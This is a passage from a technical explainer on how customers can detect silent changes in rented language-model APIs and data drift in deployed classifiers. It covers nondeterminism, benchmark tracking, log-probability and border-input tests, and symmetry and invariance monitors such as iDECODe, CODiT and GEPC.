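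In practice, the same model often gives different answers to the same request. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding has removed the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions for each request. In an article quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason answers vary. Successive requests may also go to different types of hardware, which adds variation.

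*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of that article on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the lab sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Chugh writes in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. Two tokens probably had almost the same logit at that point, so a rounding error determined which one was chosen, and the rest of the answer depended on that choice.

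When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software slows the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version and 61.5% for the lab's. Users also depend on the provider to install it.

A customer therefore has to collect several answers to each prompt and test whether the old and new answers come from the same distribution. The two-sample and permutation tests described earlier can do this once the customer has chosen a measure of difference. The choice depends partly on how much information the API returns.

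### Benchmark scores over time

The most familiar measure is the score on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the answers of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, to the same questions. OpenAI openly offered the versions as separate products, so the study compared known updates rather than searching for hidden ones.

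In one task, the models had to say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, and half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, so it was right about half the time. It would have scored close to zero on a list of only primes and close to 100% on a list of only composites.

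The first version of the paper had used only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of it, added 500 composite numbers and concluded that all four models were mostly guessing, and that the usual guess differed between versions. The later score of 84.0% does not settle the dispute, because the critique used composites without small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. Many of the random ones were even or ended in 5, so the March version could easily recognise them as composite.

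The critique's broader argument is that a model can keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. In June, GPT-4 no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to, and the average length of its answers to the prime question fell from 638 characters to four. As the critique acknowledges, a customer whose software relied on the old behaviour would have had a problem whether or not GPT-4 had kept the ability.

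Chen and colleagues also measured how often the two versions of a model gave different final answers, a measure that requires no answer key. A large change can be an improvement. On a second number puzzle, 77.2% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, and its accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%.

Frequent benchmarking is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five language models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

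### Statistics of the generated text

A customer can check for a change without an answer key by measuring simple properties of the model's text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, asked five older OpenAI models to write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. For each text they computed features such as word count, the share of long words, the variety of vocabulary and a sentiment score, which is high for cheerful language and low for gloomy language. They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of each feature between two collections of texts.

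A provider might change the model while someone is still collecting thousands of texts, so Dima and colleagues also tested mixtures, in which they replaced part of one model's texts with texts from its successor. With 11,000 texts per collection, word count distinguished 97% of pairs whose mixtures differed by three percentage points, and none that differed by two. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of the pairs that differed by two points. Most of the more elaborate features did much worse.

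Word count may have worked this well because of the models chosen. The published token totals imply that the older model's texts averaged about 107 tokens and its successor's about 284. Quantizing a model might barely change the length of its answers, and Dima and colleagues did not test this.

One experiment tested a small edit to the system prompt. Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote 3,000 book reviews, then 3,000 more after a line was added telling it to ignore the statement that it was the saddest model ever. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶, though single reviews looked normal. A matching line about the happiest model ever also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test can therefore detect such an edit, but users can infer little about its content from the direction of the shift.

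### Model Equality Testing compares whole answers

Thousands of texts per check are too many for routine use. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) needs only a few hundred because it compares answers token by token instead of reducing each one to a single number.

Their measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which both have the same token. If one answer begins "The sample shows clear" and the other "The sample contains clear", they match at three of the first four positions, if each word is one token. The test averages this similarity over pairs of old answers, over pairs of new answers and over mixed pairs, and combines the averages into a distance:

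distance = average(old, old) + average(new, new) − 2 × average(old, new)

This distance is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy. If the model has not changed, mixed pairs (one old answer and one new) are on average as similar as other pairs, and the distance is close to zero. If instead old answers match each other at an average of 12 of 50 positions, new answers at 14, and mixed pairs at 9, the distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. A permutation test gives the p-value.

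Counting matching positions is crude, because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts all the later tokens and can make two nearly identical answers look very different. It can also give two different distributions a distance of zero. But a measure that counted only identical answers would be useless with small samples, which may not contain two long answers that are the same.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models, whose weights anyone can download. They prompted each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts for 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been quantized or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization, which stores each weight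 in 16 bits instead of 32.

The prompts do not have to resemble the data used to change the model. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia extracts. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on one subject also changes its answers on others, so a fixed set of prompts can detect changes that its author did not foresee.

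The stored answers can come from the API at an earlier date or, for an open model, from a copy of the published weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used Meta's published Llama weights to audit 31 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) at nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and they flagged 11 of the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

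*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later evaluated the test less favourably. Its detection rate for quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is hardly better than chance when the false alarm rate is also 5%. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, so a customer who compares two providers may get an alarm even if both serve the same weights. Comparing an endpoint with its own past avoids the differences between providers, but a hardware upgrade can still look like a new model.

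### Log probability tracking needs one token

The answers contain only the tokens that the software happened to draw. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities used in the draw, usually for the five to 20 most likely tokens. These carry more information. If an update lowers the probability of a token from 60% to 58%, detecting the change from the tokens alone would take thousands of answers, while the log probability changes from −0.51 to −0.54 in every answer.

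Log probabilities also fluctuate with the server's load, so exact matching still fails. Chauvin and colleagues treat them as random measurements and compare averages. They send the single letter "x" several times, request one token of output and record the log probabilities of the candidates for that token. If a candidate is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest value on that list. For each candidate i, they average the old values to get a_i and the new values to get b_i. Over n candidates, the difference is

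S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|.

With three candidates, the old averages might be −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00, and the new ones −0.56, −1.11 and −3.06. The gaps are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, so their mean, S, is 0.07. Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test on the old and new responses to check whether such a difference is unusual. A difference of 0.07 is strong evidence of a change if the server's load normally moves the averages by 0.001, but not if it moves them by 0.1.

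A single meaningless letter is enough of a prompt to detect a change, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts its output probabilities for any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, was only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing detection methods, produces 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to badly damaged. Some versions are trained further on between one and 512 conversations. In others, a share of the weights is set to zero, or random noise is added to every weight. Applying the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights gave 290 variants.

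Chauvin and colleagues summarised each method's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. This is the probability that a comparison with a changed model scores higher than a comparison with an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The two rival methods were Model Equality Testing and one that compared accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test.

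| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Input and output tokens per test | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so log probability tracking's clearer advantage is its low cost. The cost estimates assume GPT-4.1's prices and hourly sampling. Based on the token counts, $0.14 a year pays for only one request an hour. Each test compares ten old responses with ten new ones, so a customer on this budget would wait ten hours for a complete new sample. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, still far less than the alternatives.

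The gap in sensitivity was larger for small changes. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in 1,000 had been removed. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions required the removal of one weight in 16, and Model Equality Testing required the removal of half the weights. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how small the change was. In the smallest of the five models, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But they used the same very low learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for both kinds of fine-tuning. Developers usually train LoRA at a much higher rate,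 so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than the ones in the benchmark.

Chauvin and colleagues also ran all their laboratory tests on one type of graphics processor, although they imitated a busy server by mixing their prompts with other people's conversations. A commercial provider may switch between several types, and the extra noise would make small changes harder to detect.

### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

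Because the method is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could run it on commercial services. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

They compared each window of 24 responses with the next one and recorded S. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They used these limits instead of the ordinary p-value threshold because testing 189 endpoints every hour at 0.05 would produce more than 200 false alarms a day. Since the method compares each window only with its neighbour, a slow drift could go unnoticed.

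This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models, whose customers might expect to know exactly what they are getting. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine at 14 endpoints, and OpenAI had none at 19.

Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 cases. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without a list of real changes, the researchers can't calculate a false alarm rate or a detection rate. Because their threshold is strict, most of the alarms are probably not due to chance, but a sudden change in S could come from new hardware as well as new weights. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial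 change in how the software converts tokens to text.

The same threshold probably missed many smaller changes, because an average difference of 1.0 in log probability means a typical candidate token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The field study therefore does not show that anyone can detect a single step of fine-tuning in a commercial service.

The method also depends on log probabilities, which most providers withhold. Chauvin and colleagues got responses from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, and only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

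### Border inputs work without log probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement with B3IT, a method that reads only the first token of each answer. B3IT relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and a small update raises the logit of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities move from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%, and a customer would need well over 100,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the formula divides the difference by 0.001 before taking the exponential. This makes the favoured token e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so a customer can notice the change from a handful of answers.

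For an ordinary prompt, a low temperature makes an update harder to detect. If one token's logit is 2 higher than any other's, that token gets practically all the probability before and after the update, so the answers stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes to the weights, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero if one token leads. They also prove that if the top tokens are tied, the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, for almost any direction in which the weights might move.

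Exact ties between logits occur in practice, although a logit can take so many values that they should almost never happen. They probably occur because computers round the logits and the server's load shifts them slightly from one request to the next. This noise makes exact matching fail at temperature zero, but it also helps to provide the prompts for this test.

The method finds border inputs by trial and error:

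1. The customer sends many very short prompts, each three times, at temperature zero.
2. She keeps those that gave at least two different first tokens, and selects five of them.
3. She sends each of the five another 50 times and stores the share of each token.
4. At every later check, she sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the shares with the stored ones.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stored and new shares of each answer. If the stored shares are 50% and 50%, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a split of two to one gives about 0.17. An unchanged model will give three identical answers to one such prompt a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is not a reliable test. It will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The average distance over the five prompts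 is about 0.25 if nothing has changed, and 0.5 if the updated model always gives the same answer to each prompt.

On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. Running a full check every hour cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, the best alternative that also reads only text, reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year. Log probability tracking was slightly better than B3IT where it was available. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change to the model was a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

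Chauvin and colleagues searched 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models, and found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. The share rose to 78% when they searched 2,000 prompts and let models write out some reasoning before answering. Each model needs its own search, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work for another. The method can fail on models that reason before answering if the provider hides the reasoning, because the customer then can't see the first token. This happened with two endpoints on Amazon's service.

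In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more, which happened at eight endpoints. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. Two others, at different companies, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had also replaced around that time, so those companies may have made a similar swap.

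B3IT has a documented success in a commercial service, the Mistral case, and log probability tracking does not. But the provider had replaced the entire model, and much cruder methods might have detected that too. The trial also can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because it was too short and five of the eight changes have no known explanation.

### Whether a detected change matters

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that don't affect the hospital's reports. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test. The correlation was moderate, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in score differences (R² = 0.392). Some of the largest distances were between endpoints that both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because the distance measured differences in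 how they failed.

Chauvin and colleagues reply that any systematic change can make research harder to reproduce, so providers should disclose it whether or not quality suffers. This gives researchers a good reason to want an alert for any change. A hospital may care only about the quality of its reports, but changes that look like routine maintenance can affect that too. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before the company identified them. At their peak, according to Chauvin and colleagues, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Such a fault doesn't change the model's weights and might affect only some servers, so a customer who sends a few probes a day could miss it.

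Providers can also make the tests more expensive or less reliable. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API, which removed much of the saving from one-token tests. A provider could also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, and stable answers to the tests would then be weak evidence about the service that customers receive.

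Chauvin and colleagues propose log probability tracking as a first stage, and an alarm would prompt a more thorough and expensive investigation. For the hospital, that investigation could mean checking the model's reports on 100 old cases against versions that a pathologist has already approved. The first stage costs a few dollars a year, which is less than the cost of an hour of the pathologist's time, so most of the expense comes from following up alarms.

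## How do symmetry and invariance checks detect drift?

An invariance check uses live inputs, whereas log probability tracking and B3IT resend the same few prompts and so cannot detect changes in the hospital's own slides or notes. The engineer compares the classifier's answer for an incoming slide with its answer for a transformed copy, such as the rotated slide in the earlier example. This comparison requires neither a label nor a second model.

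### The rules as formulas

Let T be a transformation, such as rotating an image by 90 degrees. A model f is invariant under T if, for every input x,

f(Tx) = f(x).

This rule should hold for the pathology classifier under rotations. For tabular data, swapping the first and second applicants should not change a model's decision on a joint loan application. For text, the hospital's rented language model should report the same findings when the engineer changes the patient's name in a note.

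Sometimes the answer should change along with the input. If a model draws an outline around the tumour, rotating the slide should rotate the outline by the same angle. This property is equivariance:

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here T′ is the matching change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

Software testers use a more general rule, the metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications without Test Oracles* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) writes it as f(t(x)) = g(f(x)), where t changes the input and g gives the expected change in the output. In one of the paper's examples, a program calculates the standard deviation of a list of numbers. Shuffling the list or multiplying every number by −1 should not change the result, and doubling every number should double it. A metamorphic relation can also be an inequality. For example, raising a loan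 applicant's existing debt, with everything else fixed, should not raise the estimated chance of repayment.

Comparing f's answers on original and rotated slides in effect uses f as its own reference model, so the earlier bounds on disagreement apply. If the two answers differ on 7% of slides, the error rates on the original and rotated versions must add up to at least 7%. All of these errors could be on the rotated copies, which no doctor ever sees. The check also misses any tumour that f overlooks in every orientation, and such shared errors are likely because both answers come from the same network.

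### Checking rules while a program runs

Metamorphic checks come from testing programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance, such as scientific simulations. In a thesis proposal, *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, Murphy (2008) suggested continuing the tests after release, on real users' inputs. These inputs are always relevant test cases, and they can include conditions that laboratory tests miss. The software runs a second time on a transformed copy of the input, and the user sees only the first result. Murphy listed six simple kinds of transformation: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the data, reversing its order, removing some of it and adding more.

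The later paper describes Columbus, a system that also checks individual functions inside a program. When the program calls a function, Columbus makes an isolated copy of the program's current state, runs the function there on a transformed input and compares the two results. Murphy and colleagues give an example that is close to drift monitoring. A network intrusion detector learns how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic and raises an alarm when a message looks different. Nobody can say in advance whether a given message should trigger an alarm, because that depends on what the detector has learned. But shuffling the message's bytes doesn't change their frequencies, so the result should stay the same.

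The engineer also has to find suitable rules. Murphy and colleagues propose a "discovery mode", which pairs every input change on one list with every output change on another and keeps the pairs that the program never violates. These may differ from the rules the program should follow, because a bug can hide a valid rule and a small sample can suggest a false one. This matters less for drift detection than for debugging, because if a rule held for months and then breaks, something has changed, even if the rule was never a requirement. But if it wasn't a requirement, the engineer can't conclude from the violation that one of the two answers is wrong.

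### Why drift should cause more violations

If shuffling the data even once changes the standard deviation a program calculates by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. A trained classifier, however, usually violates its symmetry and invariance rules on some inputs even when nothing has changed, so drift should show up as a higher rate of violations.

Symmetry checks can detect drift because models often learn symmetries from their training data. Designers can build some symmetries into a network's structure, but these hold for every input, so checking them could never raise an alarm. More often, developers add transformed copies of the training examples, such as rotated slides with the same label. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) points out that this does not guarantee the symmetry for all inputs, and that it is more likely to work on data similar to the training data.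 *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for image-generating models, training penalises errors where there are many training examples but constrains the network little elsewhere, so the symmetry can fail there.

Low confidence has a similar effect. Suppose f gives a familiar tumour slide a 97% probability of "tumour" in one orientation and 90% in another. The answer is the same in both. On a slide from a new scanner, rotation might cause the same seven-point shift but take the probability from 54% to 47%, which changes the answer. If drift brings in more slides near the boundary between the two answers, violations become more common even if rotation moves the output no more than before. But a model that is confidently wrong about the new slides may violate the rule no more often than before.

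### Turning single checks into a monitor

A monitor based on violations takes five steps:

1. The engineer chooses transformations that should not affect the correct answer, ideally with a pathologist's advice.
2. She applies them to reference slides from a period of good service and records the violation rate.
3. After deployment, she runs f on each live slide, or on a random sample, and on a transformed copy. She records a 1 if the answers differ and a 0 if they match.
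4. She averages these numbers over a window, such as the latest 500 slides.
5. She raises an alarm if the average exceeds the reference rate by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the reference rate is 4%, and f violates the rule on 35 of 500 live slides, or 7%. Without drift, she would expect 20 violations. The standard error of the rate is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0088,

or about 0.9 percentage points. The observed rate is three points above the reference rate, which is 3.4 standard errors. If the true rate were still 4%, a batch of 500 slides would contain 35 or more violations only about 0.1% of the time, so this is strong evidence of a change.

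That calculation treats the 4% as exact, but if it comes from 40 violations in 1,000 reference slides, it has its own sampling error. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then about 1.2 points, so the rise is only 2.5 standard errors. A large reference sample is therefore worth collecting, and it takes little effort because the slides need no labels.

Running three rotations of each of 500 slides gives more information than running one, but less than 1,500 independent tests would. A slide whose answer changes at 90 degrees is more likely to change at 180 degrees as well, so the engineer should first combine the results for each slide. Small rises require long windows to detect, and she needs about 3,500 slides for a rise from 4% to 5% to reach three standard errors. Checking every new window also raises the risk of a false alarm.

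The monitor needs to be tested before anyone relies on it. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues propose a general procedure for monitoring neural networks on live, unlabelled inputs, and recommend testing each monitor on artificially altered data. The engineer could blur old slides or shift their colours and see whether the violation rate rises. A rise would show that the monitor can react to these changes, but it might still miss the next real one.

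### Effective invariance takes confidence into account

Counting violations ignores how confident the model was. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, introduced a graded measure, effective invariance (EI). If p is the model's confidence in its answer to the original image and p_T its confidence in its answer to the transformed image, then

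EI = √(p × p_T) if the two answers are the same, and EI = 0 if they differ.

Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the same answer give √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73. The average over a batch is high only if the model is both consistent and confident, so it should fall under drift.

Measuring only how far the predicted probabilities move can miss both a changed answer and low confidence. Suppose a model gives "husky" a probability of 0.26 and "wolf" 0.25, and rotating the image swaps the two numbers. The answer changes and the model's confidence is low both times, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, is close to zero, which would indicate near-perfect invariance. When Deng and colleagues compared many models, this divergence had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy on ordinary test images. (A negative correlation is expected, since a larger distance means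 less invariance.) On three collections of more unusual images, the correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13. The correlation between EI and accuracy was at least 0.91 on all four image sets.

In the full study, Deng and colleagues tested 150 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used eight sets of images, including the ordinary test set, sketches, artworks, blurred photographs and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. The two transformations were rotation by multiples of 90 degrees and removal of colour. In every comparison they report, more accurate models had higher EI, with correlations above 0.84 after a standard rescaling of the accuracies.

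These results help someone choose among models, but a hospital has one model and changing inputs. A smaller experiment is more relevant to monitoring because it kept the model fixed and varied the data, using ImageNet-C, a collection of test sets with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. With both transformations, the correlation between EI and accuracy across these test sets was above 0.93 for each of three models and above 0.90 for each of three others.

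An engineer could use such a relationship to estimate accuracy without new labels by corrupting old labelled slides in many ways, fitting a line to the classifier's accuracy and EI, and reading off the accuracy that matches this month's EI. But a line fitted to corrupted images might not hold for real drift, such as a new patient population. ImageNet-C includes mild and severe versions of each corruption, and severe corruption lowers both EI and accuracy, so a strong correlation is not very surprising. Deng and colleagues did not test images from new geographic regions, and they warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may behave very differently. Even ordinary networks departed from the usual trend on the misclassified photographs if they were trained with heavy data augmentation. All the models date from 2022 or earlier.

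In the same comparison, average confidence alone did not track accuracy well on the unusual images. Checking whether the two answers matched worked better, and EI was somewhat better still. Counting violations is therefore a reasonable start when a model returns no probabilities.

### iDECODe tests one input at a time

A hospital may also want to know whether a particular slide is unlike the training data, so that the classifier can leave it to a pathologist. iDECODe turns a symmetry check into a conformal p-value for a single input. Its basic score is the equivariance error

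L[M(g(x)), g′M(x)],

where M is a network, g a transformation, g′ the matching change to the output and L a measure of the difference. For a classifier that should be invariant, L can be the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities.

In their image experiments, Kaur and colleagues instead trained a network to predict which transformation had been applied to an image, and used its prediction error as the score. This works only if the transformation leaves a recognisable trace. A network can detect that a photograph of a horse is upside down, but it can't infer a pathology slide's rotation angle from the rotated image alone, because tissue has no standard orientation. For the same reason, rotation is a good invariance check for tissue.

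A single transformation gives a noisy score, because an unusual image may happen to behave normally under it. iDECODe therefore draws several transformations at random, say five, and adds up the errors. It does the same, with fresh random draws, for each image in a calibration set of familiar images not used in training. The rank of the new image's total among the calibration totals gives its conformal p-value, with the same limit on false alarms as before.

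Kaur and colleagues tested iDECODe using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, as the familiar data. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from five other datasets, both for iDECODe and for a simple baseline that uses only an ordinary classifier's confidence.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence only | One transformation | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.879 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
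| LSUN (scenes) | 0.899 | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 (other everyday objects) | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
| Places365 (places) | 0.835 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

More transformations helped, but even with 20, iDECODe had a lower AUC than plain confidence on two of the five collections. CIFAR-100, the collection most like the familiar data, was the hardest to detect. With five transformations and a threshold that flagged 10% of familiar images, iDECODe flagged 94% of the house numbers but only 49% of the CIFAR-100 images. On sound recordings, its average AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for confidence.

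Detecting unusual inputs is different from detecting drift. A slide with a fold in the tissue may get a tiny p-value on a day when nothing has drifted, and drift can make all slides slightly more unusual without making any one of them stand out. In the worked example with 35 violations, the engineer expected 20 even without drift, so the evidence of drift was the total rather than any single violation.

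To monitor a stream with iDECODe, the engineer would compare the daily number of low p-values with the number expected by chance, which for 500 slides is up to ten at 0.02 or below. But every p-value depends on the same calibration slides, so if these happen to have unusually low scores, ordinary slides will look odd every day. With 999 calibration slides, one laboratory might average six such p-values a day and another 14, without drift at either. The engineer should therefore measure the ordinary daily count on separate slides instead of relying on the theoretical ten.

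iDECODe's image network, which guesses transformations, is also a separate model from the deployed classifier f. An alarm from it can reflect new kinds of input but not a change in f, whereas a violation by f itself could reflect either. If the vendor replaced f, the network's scores would stay the same.

### CODiT looks at sequences

Some faults can't be seen in any single input. If a car's camera freezes and repeats one image, every frame looks normal. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to short windows of a time series, such as 16 consecutive video frames. It uses five transformations: double speed, shuffling, reversal, reversal of the second half only, and no change. A network learns to identify which one was applied to a normal clip. All five versions of a frozen clip look the same, so the network does no better than chance and its error is high.

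Where iDECODe adds up errors to get one p-value, CODiT calculates a p-value for each of n randomly drawn transformations and combines them by Fisher's method. If t is the product of the p-values, the combined p-value is

t × Σ (−log t)^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

Five p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.00001, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.011. Together, the five mildly unusual results are fairly strong evidence.

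Fisher's method requires the p-values to be independent, and the proof in *CODiT* assumes they are, but they all come from the same window. A blurred clip may be hard to classify both when reversed and when shuffled, so its p-values would tend to be low together, and false alarms could be more common than the formula implies. However, in a test on familiar driving videos, the average false alarm rate matched the chosen threshold. Kaur and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only a single window, and that extending it to a sequence would require a new calibration set for every window, which is too slow for real-time use.

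On simulated driving videos, CODiT had an AUC of 0.997 for fog, 0.989 for night and 0.967 for snow, where one rival reached 0.975. On real videos of skidding cars, it had an AUC of 0.908 with all five transformations and 0.848 to 0.877 with sets of three. (The dataset is called "drift", which here means skidding, not model drift.) The method also works on data other than video. Using sensor records of people walking, it distinguished patients with neurodegenerative diseases from healthy people with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.760 for a simpler baseline. The 0.867 is a rough estimate because only 16 healthy people took part.

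### GEPC checks a diffusion model

Rouzoumka and colleagues look for broken symmetry inside diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. At each stage, the network computes a "score", which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would make the noisy image more probable. If mirror images were as common as originals in the training data, the score of a mirrored image should be the mirror image of the original's score. GEPC measures the departure from this rule:

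‖P⁻¹s(Px, t) − s(x, t)‖²

Here x is the image after adding noise, t the noise level, s the score and P a transformation, such as a flip, a rotation or a shift by one pixel. The network computes the score of the transformed image, P⁻¹ reverses the transformation, and the formula measures how much the result differs from the score of the untransformed image. GEPC averages this difference over several transformations and noise levels and compares the average with typical values for familiar images. It needs no additional training if a suitable diffusion model already exists.

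A simple example in the paper makes GEPC look more dependable than it is. For numbers that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the score is −(x − μ)/σ². With a sign flip as the transformation, the formula gives 4μ²/σ⁴, which is zero only if the mean is zero, so GEPC appears to detect any shift of the mean away from zero. However, this calculation uses the score of the shifted data, while a deployed network keeps the score it learned earlier. If the network learned a curve with a mean of zero, its score is −x/σ², which satisfies the symmetry exactly at every x, and the result stays at zero however far the data move. GEPC can detect such a shift only if the learned symmetry breaks down on unfamiliar data.

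The published results are mixed. Rouzoumka and colleagues tested GEPC on nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, using a network trained only on photographs of faces. GEPC had a mean AUC of 0.908, slightly below two rivals that used the same network, MSMA (0.928) and DiffPath (0.918). It also needed 16 evaluations of the network per image, compared with ten for each rival. GEPC's AUC was at least 0.999 on the five pairs that included faces, but it averaged 0.79 on the other four, compared with 0.88 for MSMA. Its AUC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 0.554, hardly better than chance, though MSMA's was also low at 0.615.

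GEPC can also show where in an image the symmetry fails. On radar images of the sea, its maps stayed dark over open water and lit up at ships and their wakes, although the network had trained on ordinary photographs. Such a map could help a pathologist see which part of a slide caused an alarm. The hospital would still need a diffusion model that works on tissue, which, like iDECODe's image network, would monitor the slides rather than the classifier.

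### Checks on language models

The same checks can run on text. If the engineer swaps "left" and "right" throughout a note, the sides in the rented language model's report should switch and its findings should otherwise stay the same. Shuffling the order of unrelated findings should not change the diagnosis. A third check could add a leading remark, such as "this looks benign to me", to a note that already states a definite diagnosis. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite evidence that leading questions can lead language models to wrong answers, so the baseline violation rate for this check may be high. The engineer could still watch for changes in that rate after the provider updates the model.

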